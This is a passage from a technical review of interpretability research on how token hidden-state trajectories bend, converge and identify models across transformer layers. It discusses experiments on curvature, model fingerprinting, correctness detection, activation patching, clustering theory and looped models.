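| Language models (6) | 0.78 | +0.121 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Hidden-state trajectories bend most sharply near the middle layers in encoders and much later in decoders. Neighbours also become more stable with depth in decoders, but hardly at all in encoders. These differences probably arise partly from which tokens each token can attend to, but the encoders and decoders also differ in size and training.

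Texts from classification and retrieval tasks gave similar results within each type of model, with mean speeds only 4% to 6% apart. But in the language models, mean curvature was about 0.35 for both of these task types and 0.26 for the others, such as judging whether two sentences have similar meanings.

The difference in curvature between types of model needs more caution. On classification tasks, curvature was 0.35 in the language models and about 0.14 in the embedders. But the formula gives a higher curvature when the same path is drawn at a smaller scale, just as a small circle bends more sharply than a large one. The number of directions also varied, because Jiang and colleagues kept enough to cover 95% of the variation at the final layer, and fewer directions tend to give shorter distances. The language models' lower speed could therefore explain part of their higher curvature, though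 probably not all of it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models can do without the layers that barely change a profile. In five models on three tasks, they skipped 20% of the eligible layers, choosing those that changed neighbours the least. The median score fell by 9.9%, compared with 5.4% when they chose layers at random. A flat stretch in this profile therefore doesn't mean that the layers do nothing.

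### Recognising a model by its step sizes

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use depth profiles to determine whether one model derives from another. A developer might want to know this if someone had fine-tuned its model and released the result under a different name. For each text, they compute three numbers at every layer from the last token's trajectory:

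- the relative step size, ρ(l) = ‖s(l)‖ / ‖x(l−1)‖
- its change from the previous layer, δ(l) = ρ(l) − ρ(l−1), set to zero at the first layer
- the net displacement from the starting vector, e(l) = ‖x(l) − x(0)‖.

At each layer, Tang and colleagues then subtract the model's average over all texts from each measure and divide by the measure's overall spread. To compare two models, they match layers by relative depth, compute the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers for each text, and average over texts and layers. They count a score of at least 0.5, a threshold from earlier work, as evidence that the models are related.

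Subtracting the average removes most of what the stage proposals describe. Suppose that two texts, A and B, have the following relative step sizes at some layer:

| Model | Text A | Text B | Average | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| Unrelated model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05, +0.05 |

The original's average profile is closer to the unrelated model's than to its own copy's, but the deviations from the average show which two models are related. Models can therefore share a broad profile, and even the same stages, while differing in which texts take longer steps at which layers.

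The main test used seven model families with eight versions each, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones. Tang and colleagues compared each family's base and instruction-tuned versions with all 56 models, using 200 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. The method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.89 for related pairs and 0.25 for unrelated ones.

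The 672 unrelated pairs are less evidence than they seem, because the seven families form only 21 different pairs of families. Tokenizer differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the method also separated Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, two families that use the same tokenizer.

The fingerprint also remained similar after extensive changes to a model. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on a further 700 billion tokens scored 0.9995 against the original, and versions cut down to 1.3 billion parameters scored about 0.88. Relative step size and displacement were enough to classify every pair in the main test. The third measure is calculated from the relative step sizes, so it adds no information.

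Unrelated models score 0.25 on average, but the score should be close to zero if their deviations had nothing in common. To some extent, the same texts therefore seem to take longer steps in different models. Simple properties of the texts, such as their length or last token, might explain this. Testing untrained models would show how much of the similarity requires learning.

Tang and colleagues compared hidden states in both trained and untrained models. For seven unrelated trained models, debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. After they reset the weights to random values, the average fell to 0.46, so training increases the similarity, but much of it is present without training. These scores are far above the maximum of 0.22 in the informal comparison of models from different families. The choice of texts may explain the difference, since Tang and colleagues used 200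 questions from one benchmark rather than 10,000 general texts.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models to escape detection. Similarity to the original fell towards −1 on the texts used for fine-tuning, meaning that the deviations were almost reversed, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's separate texts. The fine-tuning therefore changed the step sizes mostly for the texts it used and left the general pattern largely intact. Stronger versions of the attack also damaged the models' performance.

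The tests do not show what gives a family its fingerprint, because unrelated models differ in their training data, design and random starting weights. Training several models that differ only in their starting weights would show whether the fingerprint identifies a particular training run or the data and design that the runs share.

### When the predicted word stops changing

Models also differ in how late they reach their prediction. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured the settling depth of generated tokens, which is the earliest layer at which the logit lens ranks the final choice first and keeps it first in every later layer. For example, if the top-ranked words in a five-layer model are "cat", "dog", "cat", "dog", "dog", from the first layer to the last, the prediction settles at the fourth layer.

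Hu ran six models with 24 to 36 layers on nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. In every model except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the tokens did not settle until the last quarter of the layers. The share was 33% in Llama and 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled at 87% of the depth.

Each model continued the prompts in its own words, so these differences may not mean that the models process the same text at different speeds. The base Llama model often repeated itself, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, which could make its tokens settle earlier. Giving all the models the same text would remove the difference in text, and a trained lens would be better than the logit lens.

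One of the other models is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of a reasoning model. It has the same number of layers and nearly the same token embeddings as the base model, yet more than half of its tokens settled in the top quarter. So settling depth can differ considerably between closely related models, at least when each generates its own text. The deviations in step size, however, stayed similar enough to identify a model's origin.

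## What separates one token's path from another's

In Pythia-160M, all tokens share about three quarters of the squared length of an average step from one layer to the next, while the differences between tokens persist across layers. The part of the path that tokens don't share can be small, but it must contain whatever makes a model continue one text differently from another.

Suppose the final hidden states of two texts are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, and the part they share, (10, 0), makes up 99% of each state's squared length. If the output head's columns are (1, 1) for "flooded" and (1, −1) for "closed", the scores for "flooded" and "closed" are 11 and 9 in the first text, and 9 and 11 in the second. The shared part adds 10 to every score, so the small second coordinate alone determines which word scores higher. In a real model, the shared part would favour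 some words over others, but they would be the same words in every text.

### One word in two sentences

Pandey and colleagues examined 15 ambiguous words, each in two contexts. One pair of sentences is "I walked along the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". In TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, which add no position vectors, "bank" enters the first layer as exactly the same vector in both sentences. In GPT-2, the two starting vectors can differ only by their position vectors. The paths then separate as follows:

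1. In the first layer, attention adds information from earlier words, such as "river" in one sentence and "money" in the other. Apart from position vectors, this is the only way the two paths can begin to differ.
2. The feed-forward part receives two slightly different vectors and therefore adds slightly different outputs.
3. In later layers, "bank" can draw on earlier words that have themselves taken in context by then, and each difference affects the steps that follow.

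In GPT-2, the average distance between the hidden states from the two contexts rose from 0.11 at the start to 0.67 at the last layer. If these are distances between vectors of length one, the cosine similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.78, so the two states still pointed in roughly the same direction at the end. Pandey and colleagues report that the states begin to separate at 20% to 25% of the depth in all three models. The final distance was 4.9 to 5.6 times the initial distance for ambiguous words and 1.1 times for unambiguous ones.

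These numbers can't all describe the word itself. In TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, the initial distance between two occurrences of "bank" is zero, so the ratio of final to initial distance would be undefined. Pandey and colleagues probably compared averages over all the words in each sentence, as they say they do for longer prompts. If so, the distance also reflects the difference between "river" and "money". They also give two depths for GPT-2, layer 5 of 12 in the text and 22% in a table, and the caption of the accompanying figure refers to "mock data".

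Another of their examples would be a problem even if they had tracked the word alone. In "The bat flew at night", the token "bat" comes before the words that reveal its meaning, and these models process each token using only that token and earlier ones. Its path might differ from that of "bat" in "He swung the bat hard" because only the second "bat" follows helpful context, not because the model represents two different meanings.

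Other evidence also suggests that models work out such meanings partway through. According to *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Lepori and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as working out which kind of bank a text means, and with the logit lens they could read the final answer about halfway through the network. The paths may well separate earlier, because a difference has to develop before the output head can read it.

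### Related words and reasoning problems

The ambiguous words are one of five families of 30 prompts each. The other four are words from three categories (animals, vehicles and emotions), variations on a word (such as "cat" and "a large gray cat"), analogies, and short reasoning problems.

For the categories, Pandey and colleagues rescaled the hidden states to length one before computing their convergence index, so longer vectors can't inflate it. The index peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5, roughly three quarters or more of the way through each model. With shuffled category labels, it reached only 0.02 to 0.03. The late hidden states therefore seem to reflect the categories, but a higher index doesn't show that related words converge. If the mean distance within a category grows from 0.4 to 0.5 while the distance to other prompts grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the index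 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 even though the related words have moved apart.

Shuffling the layers is not a useful control here because the index is computed separately at each layer. Shuffling only reorders the same values, which removes any steady rise.

The next table gives the mean turning angle in radians.

| Prompts | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variations on a word | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
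| Words from three categories | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words in sentences | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

In Pandey and colleagues' paper, the paths for reasoning problems turn by 41° to 48° per layer (0.71 to 0.83 radians), compared with 15° to 18° for variations on a word. They suggest that curvature measures how much computation a task requires. The abstract gives the 0.71 to 0.83 range for reasoning and analogies together, but it covers only the reasoning problems.

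Prompt length could also explain the differences between families. One of the reasoning problems has about 18 tokens ("A is greater than B. B is greater than C…"), while "cat" is a single word. In GPT-2 and Llama models, the hidden state at the first position of a text has a much larger norm than the others. In GPT-2, a one-token prompt consists of only this position, while in an 18-token prompt it is averaged with 17 others. Pandey and colleagues found that the differences between families shrank to less than 0.05 radians in an untrained model, so training matters, but the differences in a trained model may reflect length as well as reasoning.

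The paper's own results suggest that something other than reasoning affects curvature. Neither "eagle" nor "a small cat" poses a problem to solve, yet the difference in curvature between their two families is 43% to 50% of the difference between word variations and reasoning problems. A better comparison would be between sentences that require an inference and sentences that don't, all of the same length and with mostly the same words.

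The statistics are also inconsistent. In GPT-2, the standard deviations are 0.11 for reasoning problems and 0.05 for word variations, so the two families should hardly overlap. With 30 prompts in each, the effect size on ranked values should be about 3.4, but Pandey and colleagues report 2.31. Until someone reruns their public code, their figures are better treated as hypotheses than as measurements.

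### Reading correctness from the steps

A stricter test of what the individual part of a path contains is to use it to predict something on new data. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, first using summary measures such as step length and curvature in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. No measure consistently matched the accuracy of picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, even when they used the correct answers to choose the decision rule.

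They then trained a classifier on the steps themselves. They joined each question to one candidate answer, passed the text through the model and computed every token's step at every layer. An LSTM, a small recurrent network, processed the steps one token at a time, from the first layer to the last, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on only the last token's hidden state at the middle layer.

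The data came from nine benchmarks covering common sense, school science and reading comprehension. With Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained the LSTM and the probe on one benchmark at a time and tested them on the others. For all eight training sets they tried, the LSTM's average accuracy on the other benchmarks was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than the probe's. But it reached only 53% after training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so not every training set produces a classifier that transfers.

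The following table shows which parts of the trajectories were useful. It gives average accuracy on the other benchmarks after training on either the harder or the easier part of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

| Input to the classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Steps of all tokens, middle layer only | 70.4% | 70.8% |
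| Steps of the last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Steps of all tokens, all layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| The same steps without their order | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Hidden states of all tokens, all layers | 83.6% | 76.6% |

Using several layers improves classification, and so does using their order. A more flexible classifier alone does not explain the gain, because the LSTM did no better than the probe when given only the middle layer. On ARC-Easy, the last token's trajectory was almost as useful as all the trajectories together.

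The evidence for using steps rather than hidden states is weaker. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting one state from the next removes information that stays the same, such as the word's identity, which forces the classifier to rely on the computation. But the hidden states worked slightly better in one column and clearly better in the other. Steps worked better only when the training set was OpenBookQA, with 76.8% against 69.9%. The subtraction may also remove less than they suggest, because the LSTM can add up the steps and recover how far each token has moved from its starting point.

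In a separate test, Damirchi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic text and applied them to ToxiGen. Steps outperformed hidden states in three of four models, but by at most 2.2 points. They attribute the transfer to "geometric invariants" in the preprint, but write more cautiously of "structural patterns" in the conference version.

### Whether location matters too

The same step can have different consequences depending on where it starts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) therefore argues that a classifier also needs information about location. In principle, a classifier could recover most of this information by adding up the steps, but a small one may not learn to do so well. The study's detector combines three parts:

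- The motion reader is the LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues, which reads the steps.
- The direction reader takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens at six layers, rescales them to length one and condenses them into 32 numbers.
- The region reader assigns the answer's last token to one of 128 learned regions, based on its rescaled states at the same six layers, and passes on only the region.

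The detector scores every candidate answer to a question and counts as correct only if the right one scores highest. The table shows its average accuracy after training on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy or CommonsenseQA. The reasoning score covers eight benchmarks, including the one used for training. Guessing would give about 28% on these. The factual score covers two benchmarks that the detector never trained on. In one, the task is to pick the true version of a sentence, and in the other it is to pick the claim that a passage supports.

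| Model | Reasoning: probe | Reasoning: steps | Reasoning: steps and location | Factual: probe | Factual: steps | Factual: steps and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% | 46.2% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 62.2% |

Steps alone did not reliably beat the probe, whose layer the researchers chose using validation data instead of fixing it at the middle. Adding location raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points. A larger LSTM did not produce this gain. It scored about ten points lower than the combined detector across four reasoning benchmarks, despite having five times as many parameters.

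In a version of the detector that scores each part separately, the direction reader was right on 73% of ARC-Challenge questions and the motion reader on 59%, while all three parts together reached 75%. On checking claims against a passage, the motion reader was the best single part, at 60% compared with 53% for the direction reader. However, the direction reader uses data from six depths, so it can also detect movement between them. The results therefore compare two ways of describing a trajectory more than they compare motion with location. Location was most useful in the middle third of Llama's layers and added almost nothing in the first third.

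The researchers also checked whether the detector might rely on wording. They could predict 8.6% of the variation in the correct answer's wording from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but at most 0.9% from the output of any of the three readers. This comparison favours the readers, because their outputs are short summaries trained only to indicate correctness. A fairer comparison would use an equally short summary of the hidden state, trained the same way.

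Answer length might still help a detector. The researchers excluded two benchmarks on which picking the shortest answer works well, and this rule does worse than guessing on the benchmarks they kept. But a detector could gain by avoiding the shortest answer on ARC-Challenge, where it is right only 9.8% of the time. The researchers report no result for picking the longest answer, and they describe a classifier based on the words alone only for one of the benchmarks they excluded.

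The signal isn't always better than the model's own probabilities either. Picking the most probable answer was much worse than the full detector on reasoning (an average of 55% against 73% in Llama), but better on all three sets of true and altered sentences. Both this study and *Truth as a Trajectory* use short answers supplied by a benchmark, so they don't show that paths can be used to detect mistakes in reasoning the model wrote itself.

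### Whether harder problems use more layers

Every token passes through all the layers, but the answer to an easy question might appear at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues tested this with short stories about families. If Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". This problem involves two relations, or "hops", and others involve up to ten. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to work it out in one pass through the layers.

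They applied the logit lens to pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer however difficult the story was. In Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for easier stories. As with settling depth, the logit lens may detect the answer at a later layer than the one where the model computes it.

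Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories in two ways. LoRA, which makes small adjustments to existing matrices, changed only the attention parts, while full finetuning changed all the weights. Both versions learned the task, but they used their layers differently:

- LoRA models found the answer at about the same depth for all difficulties. They also solved stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. GPT-2 Large remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising only from 15.6 to 15.7.
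- Fully finetuned models found the answer earlier for easy stories and later for hard ones, especially in larger models. They did worse on longer stories, and their perplexity on ordinary text rose above 1,000.

Adaptation to difficulty was therefore clearest in models that had lost their general language ability. Curth and colleagues suggest that models that keep this ability need some layers for other work, such as combining tokens into words.

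In pretrained models, neither the relative step size nor the angle between a step and the hidden state changed consistently as the stories got harder. In most of the finetuned models, steps for harder stories pointed less in the direction of the existing hidden state. The pretrained results give little support to the idea that harder reasoning generally produces a differently shaped path, although Curth and colleagues did not measure the turning angle between steps.

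Stories with more hops are also longer, so length could explain part of these effects. Curth and colleagues turned off the story generator's option to add irrelevant facts, but they could use it to make easy and hard stories the same length.

### Swapping a single hidden state

Classifiers show that a path contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Curth and colleagues took stories about brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changed from "brother" to "uncle". They then reran the model on the changed story, but replaced the hidden state at one layer and one token position with the one from the original story, a technique called activation patching.

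Let d be the original answer's score minus the changed answer's score. The recovery from a swap is

recovery = (d(patched) − d(changed)) / (d(original) − d(changed)),

or zero if this is negative. If d is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 2.5 after the swap, the recovery is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

A swap at the changed word restored the original prediction in early layers but stopped working once later tokens had taken in the information. A swap at the last token worked only in later layers, after the information had arrived. In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories. It also tended to reach the last token earlier, except when the stories contained more varied relations. After either kind of finetuning, the models used more layers to pass information between tokens in longer stories.

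The two hidden states in a swap come from the same layer, so both contain the same common translation. Replacing one with the other changes only the individual part, and this can be enough to reverse the model's answer. The experiment shows that the individual part can decide the output, but not how small it can be and still do so, because Curth and colleagues do not report the length of the difference between the two states. Measuring that length relative to the hidden state's would be simple.

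The information that matters is sometimes spread across several positions. In the finetuned GPT-2 Large, inserting a state from a "brother" story into an "uncle" story had much less effect than the reverse. The model had already passed information about the parent relation to other tokens, whose paths still carried it after the swap.

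## Theory of why token paths might converge, and its tests

Attention lets the tokens of a text change each other's paths. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this interaction and proved that it eventually gives all the tokens the same hidden state. Trained models contain much that the simplified version leaves out, and they only partly match its predictions. Separately, researchers have also studied whether paths look alike because many layers do nearly the same job.

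### Tokens as particles that attract each other

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles and depth as continuous time t. Their basic model rests on four assumptions:

- Every hidden state has length one, so the particles move on the surface of a sphere. This stands in for normalisation.
- All layers have the same weights. In the simplest case, each token's query, key and value are all equal to its hidden state.
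- There is one attention head and no feed-forward part.
- Every token attends to the whole text, including later tokens.

The path of token i then follows the equation

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and β determines how much more weight a token gives to others that point in a similar direction. Pᵢ removes the part of the weighted average that is parallel to xᵢ, because this part would only change the token's length. The rest moves the token towards the weighted average of all tokens.

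To show where this leads, Geshkovski and colleagues use an interaction energy, which for n tokens is

E = 1/(2βn²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ).

The more the tokens' directions agree, the higher the energy, and it is highest when all tokens are at one point. Its rate of change is a sum of the tokens' squared speeds, each multiplied by a positive number, so the energy rises as long as any token moves. If the values have the opposite sign, the tokens repel each other and the energy falls.

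In three or more dimensions, the tokens end up at a single point whatever the value of β, apart from special cases such as two tokens that start exactly opposite each other. They quickly form a few clusters, which may then take a very long time to merge. If two tokens are at right angles, each gives the other a weight of 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 27% for β = 1 but 0.005% for β = 10. At β = 10, a model with a few dozen layers would stop long before two clusters at right angles merged.

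Geshkovski and colleagues found evidence of convergence in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer 24 times. When they passed one Wikipedia paragraph through it, the share of token pairs pointing in nearly the same direction grew towards the last layer, and grew further when they applied the layer 48 times. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews later results, including that the type of normalisation changes how fast tokens converge.

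### One step with three tokens

Suppose, for example, that three tokens lie on a circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, and that β is 1. Token A is at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.87) and C at (−1, 0). A's dot products with A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives A's attention weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

The weighted average of the three tokens is (0.67, 0.30). Removing the part parallel to A leaves (0, 0.30), and adding this to A gives (1, 0.30). Rescaling the result to length one puts A at an angle of 17°. The table shows the same step for all three tokens.

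| Token | Weights on A, B and C | Angle before | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0° | 17° |
| B | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 | 60° | 50° |
| C | 0.10, 0.16, 0.74 | 180° | 172° |

The gap between A and B shrinks from 60° to 33°. C also moves towards B, but B moves away slightly faster, so the gap between them grows from 120° to 122°. A and B are forming a cluster that does not yet include C. The energy rises from 0.74 to 0.82, and it would be 1.36 if all three tokens were at the same point.

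### Tokens of one text and tokens of separate texts

The theory concerns tokens that attend to each other, which only tokens of the same text do, so it does not predict that tokens of separate texts will follow a common path. The basic model treats all directions on the sphere alike. If all three tokens started 90° further round the circle, they would gather at a point 90° further round. Two texts can therefore collapse to quite different points.

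Attraction between tokens cannot explain the bundle that Sarfati and colleagues found in GPT-2, because it consists of last tokens from separate pieces of *Walden*. Quemy did not find tokens drifting towards crowded regions, but this does not conflict with the theory, because he averaged over tokens from separate texts. Real weights favour some directions over others, which could give separate texts a common path, but the basic model assumes that weights have no such preference.

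Adding the same vector to every token's hidden state can also look like attraction, because it raises the cosine similarity between two tokens without changing the distance between them. To detect attraction within a text, researchers therefore need to subtract the mean hidden state or measure distances as well as angles.

### When tokens converge and when they spread apart

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, allow more general matrices and let the hidden states change length. They still use the same weights at every depth and leave out normalisation and the feed-forward part. Let W be the matrix that determines attention scores, so that token i's score for token j is xᵢᵀWxⱼ. Let V be the value matrix, and let A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if vᵀAv is positive for every vector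 v other than zero, and negative definite if it is always negative. For symmetric A, Pham and colleagues prove the following:

- If A is positive definite, the distances between tokens never shrink.
- If A is negative definite, the distances never grow. If W is also positive definite, all tokens converge to zero.

They measure these distances with A, as the square root of ±(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀA(xᵢ − xⱼ). They also prove that all tokens grow without limit if V has only positive eigenvalues and all start on one side of a suitable plane through the origin.

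The proof about distances is short. Define f(u) = log Σⱼ exp(uᵀWxⱼ), so that the equation of motion becomes A dxᵢ/dt = ∇f(xᵢ). The function f is convex, which means that its slope never decreases along a straight line. Therefore

(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ A (dxᵢ/dt − dxⱼ/dt) ≥ 0,

and (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀA(xᵢ − xⱼ) can never fall. If A is positive definite, this quantity is a squared distance. If A is negative definite, it is minus a squared distance, so the distance itself can't grow.

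With W and V both equal to the identity, A is the identity too, and the distances between tokens never shrink. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens cluster with the same matrices, but they fix the length of the hidden states. When the length can change, distances can grow while directions converge. For example, tokens at (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 2 units and 11° apart, but if they move to (100, 2) and (100, −2), they are 4 units and only 2° apart. Consistent with this, Pham and colleagues find that diverging tokens form a few groups that move in similar directions.

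How a model encodes word order may also affect convergence. Adding position vectors, as GPT-2 does, shifts the point to which each token converges but does not otherwise change the dynamics. Rotary encoding, which Llama models use, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Pham and colleagues argue that rotary encoding makes convergence less likely. They support this with simulations and with trained models stripped of normalisation and feed-forward parts, in which distances grew faster with rotary encoding. However, the version they analyse also adds two learned matrices, so the rotation may not be the only cause.

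They also trained networks whose attention matrices had to meet the conditions for convergence or divergence. In networks without normalisation and feed-forward parts, hidden states shrank or grew over the layers as predicted. The next table gives the performance of complete models, averaged over five runs. WikiText-103 and EnWik8 are collections of Wikipedia text, and lower scores are better on both. ImageNet accuracy is the share of pictures that a vision transformer classified correctly.

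| Constraint on attention | WikiText-103, perplexity | EnWik8, bits per character | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| Convergence | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
| Mixed | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Divergence | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The order is the same in all three tests, but the differences are small. Forcing the attention matrices into the convergent regime raised perplexity by only 2%. In a complete model, normalisation restores the length of a shrinking state before it enters the next part, and the feed-forward part can push tokens apart again. The tokens may therefore not converge even if the model meets the conditions for convergence.

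### Clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

*Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of the theory on complete models. The models were BERT, two sizes of ALBERT and all four sizes of GPT-2. The inputs were eight texts of about 23 to 512 tokens, including English and French prose, code and mathematics, plus a string of repeated full stops as a control. The table shows the share of token pairs in a text that reached a cosine similarity above 0.9.

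| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT Base, 12 passes through its layer | about 0 |
| ALBERT Base, up to 48 passes | about 1 |
| ALBERT Base, random weights | 1 by about the third pass |
| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 passes | below about 0.30 |

A clustering algorithm that can leave tokens unassigned found groups of tokens in every model. The groups lasted over several layers, and formed and changed at similar depths for different texts. This fits the prediction of long-lived clusters. The collapse of the trained ALBERT Base is weaker evidence, because it appeared only when the model ran for more passes than it was trained for.

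With random weights, the energy generally rose from layer to layer, but in every experiment with trained weights it fell at some point, contrary to what the basic theory predicts. The fall means that something in the trained models pushes tokens apart at some layers. It doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only a restricted set of matrices and leaves out the feed-forward part.

Comparing trained and random weights suggests that training slows the collapse. In GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base, tokens became far more alike with random weights than with trained ones. But tokens in trained GPT-2 Small were more nearly parallel than those in GPT-2 Large with random weights, and there was no random version of GPT-2 Small for comparison. The effect of training may therefore depend on model size.

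The measurements may also overstate attraction because they do not subtract the mean hidden state. An offset shared by all the hidden states could produce much of the high similarity in GPT-2 Small. The post's other evidence of collapse is that GPT-2 Small's hidden states had an effective rank of only about 1.6, but this was calculated without normalizing the states to equal length. In GPT-2, the first token's state is often far longer than the rest and can lower the effective rank almost by itself.

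Even so, the random networks show that tokens can become alike without any learning, probably because attention with random weights gives each token roughly the average of the tokens it can attend to, so the tokens' directions converge. Paths in Sarfati and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 were also nearly parallel, so part of the similarity between paths comes from the architecture.

### Models that repeat their layers

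The proofs assume the same weights at every depth, which is nearly true of looped models. These models pass the hidden states through the same block of layers several times to do more computation without more parameters. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems. At each layer and pass, they measured how far the hidden state was from its position at the 128th pass.

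In Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama retrofitted with loops, the states quickly stopped changing from one pass to the next. Each layer had its own fixed point, so a token's state came to follow the same closed loop on every pass. The attention patterns also stabilized. In the fourth model, Ouro, the states kept drifting.

A block with two layers and one number per hidden state shows how such a loop arises. The first layer divides the state by four and adds a number e that represents the text. The second layer doubles the result. With e = 3 and a starting state of 0, the states are:

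1. First pass: 3, then 6.
2. Second pass: 4.5, then 9.
3. Third pass: 5.25, then 10.5.

The states approach 6 after the first layer and 12 after the second. Starting at 40 leads to the same loop. With e = 5, the loop runs between 10 and 20. The fixed points therefore depend on the text but not on the starting state, so convergence over passes doesn't make the paths of different texts alike.

Whether the states settle depends partly on input injection, which means feeding the text into the block again on every pass. Blayney and colleagues tested this in 12-layer networks with random weights. With input injection, the states settled under most types of normalisation, though not under Ouro's, and without it they never settled. In one design without input injection, the cosine similarity between passes was high only because the hidden states kept growing, which made each new step small by comparison.

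An approximation that ignores the nonlinear parts helps explain the effect. It gives the state after the next pass as Mx + Be, where x is the current state, e represents the text, and M and B are matrices. The state converges if every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below one. Without input injection, M is the identity, so its eigenvalues are all one. In three retrofitted models, the largest eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52, so if only M mattered, a displacement would eventually shrink by about half on each pass.

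An ordinary transformer need not have such fixed points, because each layer has different weights and runs only once. If one layer leaves a state unchanged, the next may still change it. The behaviour of looped models is therefore not evidence for an attractor in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, though it does show that a repeated computation can produce a repeated path if the design keeps the computation stable.

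Some looped models also resemble ordinary ones in how their attention changes over depth. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, repeated a profile much like the Llama family's on every pass. Ordinary models retrofitted with loops repeated only the middle part of their original profile. Huginn-0125's profile didn't match that of any ordinary model they knew of, so looping does not always lead to the same sequence.

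### Whether layers compose, refine or average

In an ordinary transformer, layers with different weights could still do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what additional layers contribute. In composition, each layer builds on the previous layer's result to reach a new level of abstraction. In smooth refinement, the layers approximate a smooth curve, and adding layers makes the approximation more accurate. In averaging, many layers attempt the same change with different errors, which partly cancel. The accounts make different predictions about trajectories in a model with L layers. The table's last column gives the part of the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, that depends on depth.

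| Account | Effect of adding layers | Neighbouring steps | Loss from limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Early steps stay the same and new ones follow; simple inputs stop changing early | No general prediction | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | The same curve in shorter steps | Nearly the same direction | Proportional to 1/L³ after full training |
| Averaging | More, shorter attempts at the same change | Weakly related because of their separate errors | Proportional to 1/L |

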